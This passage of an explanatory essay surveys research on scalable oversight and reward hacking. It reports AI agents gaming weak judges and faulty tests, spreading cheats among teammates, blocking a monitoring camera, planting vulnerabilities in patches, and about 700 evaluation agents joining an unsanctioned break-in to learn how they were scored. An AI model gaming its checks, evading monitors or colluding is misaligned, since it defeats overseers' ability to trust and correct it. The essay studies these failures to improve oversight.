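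The correction doesn't settle the whole question. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the second story experiment, the programming experiment or the study with human judges, though they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. One of the original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not read the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

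They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the 2024 figures give little indication of how strongly ordinary training acts on that incentive. The original experiment is better evidence for the theory of partial observation, because it shows what an agent learns when neither it nor its checker can see the facts.

### Rubrics

Much of the concern has since moved to the rubrics that AI judges use to score open-ended work. A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because it leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two failures.

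The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. In each run, a single AI judge, called the verifier, supplied the rewards. The verifier was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

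Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the agent's verifier had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The weak verifier made more mistakes as training went on, and an audit before training would have been little help in predicting this increase. On the untrained agent's medical answers, the verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected another 6.8%, judged by the panel's majority. It typically erred by accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting a point the answer never stated, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed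 during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the agent answer with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write that answer with and without the rubric. As the agent learns to satisfy the rubric, the two likelihoods should converge. With the weak verifier, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's scores kept rising.

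A stronger verifier did not make up for what the rubric left out. On the medical questions, three judges using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained under the strong verifier to those of the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges assessed the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and nearly three for conciseness.

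The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding faults. As with certificates, it is much easier to confirm that something is present than that nothing is wrong. Training on these rubrics rewards long answers full of claims, and the trained models wrote such answers, with more false claims among them.

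This explanation is based on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights to see whether the answers improved, and they trained only once in each setting. The panel members are language models too and may miss the same problems as the verifier, although they agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

### Which weaknesses does training find?

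A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one an agent is exploiting or when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) avoided this problem by introducing biases deliberately. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second looked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found that feature. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

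The experiments covered four features (certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a particular format) on two sets of tasks, for eight settings in total. In six of them, the agent learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the agent never exploited the bias during the run, perhaps because the feature appeared too rarely in its answers for training to reinforce it.

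Exploitation began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers. In those cases, training reinforced the feature along with the good work before the agent came to depend on the bonus. When the feature was more common in poor answers, rewards for good work discouraged it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that a bias is harder to notice early on when it resembles quality.

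The agents also did worse at the task than agents trained with a clean reward. On a test of health questions, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected models scored as well as before on a general test of chatbot quality, which uses its own AI judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge gave higher scores for some of the same features.

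In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness an agent would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is the share of the agent's answers that show a given pattern, multiplied by the chance that the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge a quarter of the time produces about 2.6 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers produces about 0.7, even if it fools the judge 90% of the time. The first pattern should therefore take over sooner, although the judge is much better at catching it.

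A small language model was trained on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven different judges. In 12 of the runs, the agent learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. The first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but in only six of them it was also the pattern that fooled the judge most often.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether an agent would exploit it. When two related judges were used to train the same starting models on hard problems, agents exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. The more accurate judge was better at grading ordinary answers but easier to fool with the patterns the agent produced.

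All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. On a hard problem, a successful cheat may be the only answer in its comparison group to earn a reward, and it then gets a boost about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. This adds to the effect in the worked example, where a hollow answer gains the lead because correct ones are rare. Both effects are strongest on hard problems, where an overseer most needs a reliable checker.

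The researchers also blocked the winning pattern in two runs and trained again. The agent found a different weakness, taking only 10 to 20 steps longer than it had taken to find the first. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after that, because the agent's habits change. In several runs, the agent later replaced the original winning pattern with one that fooled the judge more often.

These results apply to agents that already sometimes produce the bad patterns. The untrained model did so only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to teach it the patterns before the main training. In three control runs without this preparation, the model did not exploit any weakness in the checker. The researchers also looked for only 14 known patterns, and a more capable agent might find a weakness that such an audit would miss.

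An agent may first learn to cheat from other models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on worked examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

### Agents that learn how the checker works

In all these experiments, the agent found the weakness by chance, and the reward then reinforced the behavior that exploited it. More capable agents can also investigate the checker. In July 2026, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI carried out the break-in at Hugging Face mentioned earlier. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board,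 and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their account shows agents studying the scoring system, but it concerns an evaluation, so it doesn't establish that past rewards taught the agents to behave this way. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the report, adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An overseer that relies on such records may first have to check that they are genuine.

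Agents can also learn from one another what a checker will accept. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated.

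In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid found that the gap between teams and agents working alone came from a single line in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated, even though the instructions still forbade it.

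From the second round on, agents in teams could also read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. If one agent's cheat passed, the whole team could see that it had worked, so a way to fool the checker could spread through the team without further training.

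## Is judging hard work easier than doing it?

Many plans for overseeing capable agents assume that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, defends this assumption in his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

Leike aims to build an AI system that does useful research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), not to solve alignment once and for all. People would concentrate on evaluating the results, with help from other AI systems. In recursive reward modelling, developers train assistants that help people evaluate work, use those evaluations to train a stronger system, and then use that system's help to evaluate harder work. Leike expects this to stop working eventually but thinks it only has to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

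The essay supports the assumption with examples from several fields. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Football fans who could never play professionally can see who is winning. Shoppers can compare two phones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that promotions and firings would be essentially random if these assessments carried no information.

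Leike gives figures for academic peer review, the hardest of these cases. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. When the conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. At 77% agreement, the committees disagree on 23% of papers, and the first committee alone accepts half of those, or 11.5% of all papers. The second committee would therefore reject 46% of the papers that the first one accepted. Leike notes that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk,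 so reviewers can at least recognise work that stands out.

Leike accepts that none of this proves that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But if it weren't, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution again.

This reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because human research may have it too. Elsewhere in the same essay, Leike writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress. And unlike an AI system, a human researcher doesn't usually go through thousands of rounds of training that reward whatever reviewers approve.

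### What "easier" can mean

The slogan "evaluation is easier than generation" can mean that checking work takes less effort than doing it, that the check is accurate, or that it stays accurate even when whoever did the work is trying to pass the check. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The NeurIPS figures show that writing takes more than 80 times as much work as reviewing. They are weak evidence of reviewers' accuracy, since two committees with the same taste for fashionable topics would agree whether or not the papers were good. They also don't show how well reviewers would do against authors who try to fool them.

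A check that is usually accurate can still fail when someone tries to cheat it. A bank clerk can tell a customer's signature from a stranger's scribble in a second and will nearly always be right, until someone practises forging it. Leike lists signatures as an exception to the rule that judging work is easier than doing it, because it is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours. Encryption is another exception, because anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog.

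Leike argues that people with AI assistance have an advantage over agents of similar ability. Suppose a judge can reliably evaluate work by someone more skilled, up to some margin. The slogan that judging is easier than doing implies only that this margin is greater than zero. Overseeing a particular agent requires a margin at least as large as the agent's lead over the judge, and the examples from sport and shopping don't show how large the margin is for research.

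### What buyers can't see

Markets provide some of the best evidence both for and against the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, or contain contaminants. Testing them takes laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only judge them by how they feel after taking them. As a result, low-quality products flood the market.

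Expert work is often more like a supplement than a phone, because buyers have trouble judging its quality. A business owner who can't program can see that an archive importer opens files with accented names, but won't think to ask what it does with a file name that points outside the destination folder. Knowing which questions to ask is a large part of expertise, so the people who most need an expert are often the least able to choose one. Shoppers overlook flaws even in a refrigerator, such as an awkward shelf that annoys them every day for ten years. Markets therefore reward makers for the qualities that buyers check, and reward learning similarly rewards agents for the qualities that their evaluators check.

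A large piece of work is harder still to check, because a flaw could be anywhere in it. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which is unsafe, and a reviewer notices an unsafe function 90% of the time and wrongly suspects a sound one only 1% of the time. After reading the whole program, the reviewer will have about ten false suspicions and probably the real one, and will have to investigate them all. A reviewer who reads only half the program will miss the flaw at least half the time.

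The author also has the advantage of choosing which techniques to use. A careful programmer can write the importer using only techniques whose behaviour is obvious, but a reviewer has to understand whatever the author chose. The same asymmetry appears in theory. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that counts to ten, but the halting problem shows that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it stops.

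Defenders of the slogan have a good answer to this example. An overseer who wants a program that stops doesn't need to judge every possible program. If the agent submits one that stops only when it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, the overseer can refuse it and ask for something simpler. Someone who wants a pile of sand at least six inches tall can reject one that is too close to six inches to judge and ask for a taller pile. In both cases, the overseer makes the agent responsible for producing work that is easy to check.

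An overseer can reject answers it can't check when plenty of acceptable answers are easy to check. For example, an overseer that wants a program that stops loses nothing by refusing obscure ones, because endless others obviously stop. But asking again won't help when the overseer cares about something it can't measure. A buyer can keep demanding a taller pile of sand, but someone who hasn't realised that refrigerator shelves can be annoying won't know to ask for a refrigerator without the annoying shelf. The next refrigerator will be better on the qualities the buyer mentioned, but may still have that shelf.

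### Work made to pass inspection

Another limit, according to Leike, is that evaluators may find it much harder to judge work designed to mislead them. AI systems that play Go far better than any person still lose to simple tricks. In alignment research, an AI system could plant a backdoor (a hidden way to make a model misbehave) by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read all the training code and find nothing wrong.

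In many of Leike's examples, the evaluator can also see the outcome. Fans see the score, shoppers read reviews by people who have used the phone for months, and an employer finds out whether the project shipped. Leike treats it as an open question how much easier it is to evaluate work than to do it when such feedback is unavailable. Overseers who suspect that a program contains an attack can't safely run it to see what it does, and Leike suggests that rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to essentially every question about what a program does, also implies that no general procedure can certify that arbitrary code is harmless.

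A checker can lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well language models judge other models' answers to questions from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The study used 14 models with publicly available weights, plus GPT-4o. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of right or wrong. The judges were better at recognising correct answers when the problems were easy, and they caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors.

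Strong models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make tend to look more like good work. An overseer who measures a checker on today's agent will therefore overestimate how many of the next agent's errors it will catch. Judges that were better at solving problems were generally also better at judging solutions, as one would expect if both draw on much the same knowledge. *Variation in Verification* measured ordinary mistakes, but an agent in training may also learn whatever patterns its particular judge overlooks, as happened in the experiments with faulty checkers.

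### How much oversight can a project afford?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people could usually understand any one of an agent's actions if they investigated it for long enough, but the agent takes far too many actions for them to do that every time. He considers this case more important than the one much of this discussion assumes, in which the overseer either can or can't judge an action. On his view, scalable oversight should produce better judgments for the same amount of human time, or equally good judgments in less.

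Figures from Leike's essay show how quickly the labor of review grows. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, went through about 300,000 training episodes, which Leike considers few enough for people to label by hand. At one minute each, labeling would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. If each episode produced a research paper that needed 12 hours of review, reviewing them all would take 3.6 million hours, or about 1,800 years. The reviewers might be able to judge every paper, but no project would pay for that much review.

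A project has to decide how much human effort to spend on each action, and that decision affects how subtle a fault the overseer can detect. If a security flaw takes three hours to find, a million one-minute labels may all miss it. Shlegeris asks whether larger models will learn from fewer examples. If they do, developers might do best to collect far fewer labels and put much more effort into each one, an option he thinks people often neglect when they imagine future oversight.

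He also distinguishes producing too few labels from producing them too late. An agent that has to wait a day for approval of a risky command gets less done, even if its reviewers can handle the volume. Late labels also hurt training, because the agent has changed by the time they arrive and may no longer show the labelled behaviour.

In a discussion below the post, a commenter asked what it would mean for a person to understand an action. The reply gave the example of an agent that fixes a bug, tests its code and submits a patch. The reviewer needs to know how good the patch is and whether it does harm, and can read the agent's whole record of work to find out. This is easier than confirming that the agent did the best it could, because the reviewer doesn't need to know what the best possible patch would be.

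Shlegeris accepts that some actions can't be overseen on any budget. If overseeing an action would cost more than the entire project, it makes no practical difference whether people could eventually have understood it. He expects such actions to matter less at first, because he thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that spending a project's whole budget would fail to expose a dangerous action by one of these systems, but very plausible that spending only the amount available per action would fail.

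This view makes the problem easier to work on, since researchers can measure how the quality of oversight changes with the money spent on it. Shlegeris suggests doing so for tasks such as searching code for backdoors. But the argument holds only if extra effort produces better verdicts. A reviewer who starts from a wrong assumption can spend a whole day confirming it, and in the oracle model described earlier, even a million times the agent's effort gave the overseer almost no advantage.

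### Yudkowsky and Irving

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI safety debate, endorsed Shlegeris's account in a comment and linked to a paper and a forum post of his own. He described doubly-efficient debate as addressing the "purest quantitative situation", in which people could judge every step and the protocol saves them time. His work on obfuscated arguments starts to add back the aspects that aren't purely quantitative, such as flaws that a judge couldn't trace even with more time to read.

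At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, each holding a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that "superalignment", the task of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, was probably beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

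Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions as well as mathematics. Someone could accept every theorem about debate and still expect companies in a hurry to use a weak judge, skip the expensive checks or misread the results. Even a person who trusted the institutions might think superhuman work was impossible to check.

Yudkowsky's and Irving's earlier writing shows more directly how they differ on checking. Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2016 paper with the examples of plagiarism and hidden messages, while Irving's debate proposal relies on a second AI system to point out faults that a person would miss. They disagree about cases where no available system can find the fault, or where a system could find it but has no incentive to. The 2016 examples suggest that such cases are easy to create, but Irving's theorems give conditions under which an honest debater can still win.

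Experiments have not yet shown how often real tasks meet those conditions. Irving says that oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments, whether or not they used debate, have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes for more studies with human participants, and for datasets built to provoke such arguments. Until then, good results from debate experiments are weak evidence that obfuscation is rare.

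### People judging with AI help

Leike's optimism came partly from an experiment at OpenAI in which a language model wrote critiques of text for human evaluators. With the critiques, people found 50% more flaws than they did alone. The size of the effect surprised Leike because the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. He suggests that the evaluators may not have been very careful, or that even a fairly weak model is good at noticing random flaws.

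If people working alone find 40 of 100 flaws, a 50% increase brings them to 60 and still leaves 40 undetected. The researchers also tried to measure how many flaws the model could detect but left out of its critiques. They compared how well it could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could point out what was wrong, and called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggests that the model's critiques included most of the flaws it could detect. But it didn't shrink as models grew larger, which Leike found worrying.

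Bowman and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2022. They had people answer exam questions, and questions about long stories under time pressure, while talking to an unreliable chatbot. The people did substantially better than they did unaided, and better than the chatbot alone.

Later work was less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. The forms of assistance they tested gave no overall advantage. In the first study, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the system was wrong. In the second, people grew more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, whether or not the answers were correct.

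They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic research and concluded that its good results were probably due in part to the evaluators knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Reviewing a mostly reliable system's answers can make the results worse. Suppose the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer catches six of the ten errors but also overturns nine of the 90 correct answers. That leaves 87 correct answers, three fewer than without the reviewer. A test of assisted judging therefore has to compare the result with accepting all the system's answers, as well as with the judgments of unaided people.

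### Can anyone judge alignment research?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the ability that Leike's plan depends on. Their benchmark, *TASTE*, measures how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out what questions might have prompted those proposals, then write 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. One question was whether an AI system trying to get past its monitors would benefit from noticing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

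Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. For each question, four of them read the proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

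| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

On first reading, experienced researchers agreed about which proposal was better hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and discussion alone didn't increase agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and still felt strongly confident, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons made after discussion.

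This is a more direct problem for Leike's argument than any model's score. Judging each proposal took only about ten minutes, including the discussion, but the verdicts were mostly unreliable. The NeurIPS committees did better, though they reviewed finished papers with results, and each committee combined several opinions. Someone reviewing a proposal has to predict what an experiment would find and whether it would matter.

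Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. About 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal and another 9% because someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time or help could fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases or how future AI systems would behave, which careful reading can't settle. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

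Baig and colleagues built a test with clearer answers by keeping only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs. This left 92 pairs. To estimate human accuracy, they drew scores from researchers in the other discussion pair. These scores matched the labels 77% of the time.

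The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the weakest matched about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that it was doing better than guessing.

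Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some of them, but their explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

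A low score on TASTE shows that a model can't stand in for these researchers, but not that it is wrong about which research would succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals and each label reflects one person's opinion. A model with better judgment than the researchers could lose marks for disagreeing with them. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* also objects that both the researchers and the model were too constrained, since ten minutes is short for a considered opinion and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

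The way Baig and colleagues made the proposals may also have lowered the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 graded several rounds of candidates before any person saw them, and only the highest-rated ones remained. This selection left other AI judges with fewer obvious differences between the proposals. Training an agent on an AI judge's scores would apply the same kind of selection much more strongly.

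Every model Baig and colleagues tested except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the weakest model's 41% may just be bad luck. But if a model reliably preferred proposals that experts rate poorly, an agent trained on its judgments would learn to write more such proposals.

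## What can be done with tasks that no one can check?

Some work comes with no certificate, has effects that no forecast covers, and contains faults that no reviewer could find in the time available. The overseer still has to score it or decide whether to allow it. The overseer can refuse the work, mark it down, or check at random and impose very heavy penalties for the few faults it catches. Developers can also train the agent on work that people can check and rely on that training to carry over to work that they can't.

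### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

Christiano objects to the first idea, described earlier, because refusal gives up many useful actions and every action has consequences nobody has traced. A milder rule that only discounts unfamiliar actions also gives up useful ones, and it can leave dangerous ones unpenalized. In the earlier example of three patches, the overseer valued an elegant but insecure patch at 0.9 and an unfamiliar one at 0.5, although the unfamiliar patch was worth 0.95. If the overseer takes 0.3 off anything unfamiliar, the best patch drops to 0.2, but the insecure one stays at 0.9 because the overseer thinks it understands that patch.

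Asking an agent to explain a plan that no one can check doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that searches through enough plans may find a harmful one with an ordinary-sounding explanation. Penalising confusing plans then favours harmful plans that are easy to explain.

Caution works better against harm that takes several steps to set up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method for this case in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. If r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next and so on, the agent learns to maximise

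r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is the overseer's approval, a judgment made at the time of how useful the action will be later on. The agent gets no credit for a later reward unless the overseer foresaw the benefit.

In one experiment on the training method MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed the model's own tests. Suppose that programs pass careful tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.6 for careful tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the reward for the test-writing step is only the overseer's score for the tests. An overseer who can see that the tests are trivial will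 give them a low score, and the program's later success in passing them does not raise the reward for writing them.

Another experiment used a simulated agent that pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to deliver only one box, and a camera was supposed to stop it after that, but the agent earned a reward for every box. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera's view and then deliver more boxes. With MONA, blocking the camera earned nothing, and the agent delivered one box as intended.

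Under MONA, the agent can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent harm that fits into a single action. The insecure importer patch is one action, and an overseer who hasn't thought of crafted archives will approve it as readily as they would without MONA. The overseer also has to decide whether to approve an action before seeing its result. If the overseer starts approving whichever opening moves led to high scores, the agent again has a reason to block the camera. The experiments were small and used loopholes that the researchers already knew about, so they show that the method removes a particular incentive, but not how much less useful work a large system would do with it.

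### How cautious should the overseer be?

Any rule that discounts unfamiliar actions needs a number that sets how strongly to discount them. If the number is too low, harmful actions get through, and if it is too high, the agent does almost nothing. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) set this number by trial and error while the agent is working.

Their method starts from a default action y₀ that everyone considers safe, such as doing nothing or making the smallest possible change. Several weak overseers score each action the agent proposes. Let qᵢ(y) be the score that overseer i gives action y. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the default,

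Δ(y) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(y) − qᵢ(y₀)|.

The system then picks the action with the highest value of V(y) − λΔ(y), where V is the agent's own score for the action and λ is the level of caution. Suppose three overseers give the default patch 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and give a more thorough patch 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. The thorough patch's penalty, Δ, is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4. If the agent scores the thorough patch at 1.0 and the default at 0.2, the system picks the thorough patch as long as λ is below 2. The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do. But because the penalty counts increases and decreases in score alike, it also applies to a patch that every overseer considers much better than the default.

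After each action, the system observes the harm ℓ, between 0 and 1, and adjusts its caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the developers will accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first n actions is at most

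α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n,

where λ₀ is the initial level of caution and λ̄ is a level high enough that the system always chooses the default. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the bound is about 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, which is unusual for a guarantee about machine learning.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real bug reports. For each report, a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to put a vulnerability in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. Each saw the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project, but was not told what kind of vulnerability to expect.

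The first three columns of the table show some of the results. The last column gives a comparison without overseers. It shows the share of bugs that would be fixed, on average, by choosing at random between the minimal patch and the thorough one, with the odds set to produce the same rate of planted vulnerabilities.

| Accepted rate of harm (α) | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by random choice |
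|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to its target throughout, as the theorem predicts. But with a 5% target, the system fixed only 14.3% of the bugs, barely more than the minimal patches did, while the thorough patches would have fixed 29%. Random choice did almost as well, falling short by fewer than four bugs out of 300 at every target. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the adjustment rule works, but only weak evidence that these overseers could tell a sabotaged patch from a sound one.

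Caution lowered performance less in a text adventure game. Players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people, but in this game honest play is often a good way to win too. With no target for violations, the agent committed them at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. A 15% target reduced the rate to 12.7%, and the score was 55.5, which is no worse given how much scores varied. A 5% target reduced the rate to 6.2% but also lowered the score to 39.5.

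The main difficulty with work that nobody can check is that the system has to observe the harm. In the patch experiment, the researchers knew where the vulnerabilities were because they had asked for them. In real use, a vulnerability that nobody finds counts as a harmless action and lowers λ. If only one harmful action in five is detected, the system will settle at an observed rate of 5% and a true rate of 25%. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee holds despite random errors in the observations, but missed faults don't average out because they all make the observed rate too low.

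The guarantee also holds when reports of harm arrive late, but a long delay makes it weak until the agent has taken many actions. If reports can arrive up to D actions late, the bound rises by D/n. Most of the faulty Linux security fixes described earlier were discovered after 50 to 200 days. An agent that writes 100 patches a day produces 20,000 in 200 days, so it would need about 11 years, or 400,000 patches, before the delay's addition to the bound fell to five percentage points.

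Overman and Bayati also say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. A system could meet a 5% target and still take a harmful action that is irreversible.

### Punishing the few faults that come to light

An overseer that seldom catches a fault could try to compensate with a larger penalty. Saunders takes this principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it has to be.

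Suppose a forbidden action earns the agent 1 if nobody notices and costs it a penalty P if somebody does, and that the overseer notices once in 1,000 times. On average, the action is worth

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × P,

which is less than nothing when P is above 999. In the earlier case of a copied essay, the overseer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the source, so the penalty for copying would have to be above 9,999. The overseer never has to become a better reader, because the agent knows it copied and can work out that copying doesn't pay.

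A penalty of any size has no effect if detection is impossible. For example, if the cat pictures hide encrypted messages and the overseer has no way to get the key, the chance of detection is practically zero.

Mistaken accusations also limit the rule. Let p be the chance of catching a forbidden action and f the chance of flagging an honest one by mistake, and suppose each action earns 1 when it passes. The penalty P must be greater than (1 − p)/p to make the forbidden action's expected reward negative, and less than (1 − f)/f to keep the honest action's expected reward positive. Both are possible only if f is smaller than p. If the overseer catches one forbidden action in 1,000, it must wrongly flag fewer than one honest action in 1,000. Human reviewers are far less accurate than that. In the METR study described earlier, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that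 their own projects had already accepted.

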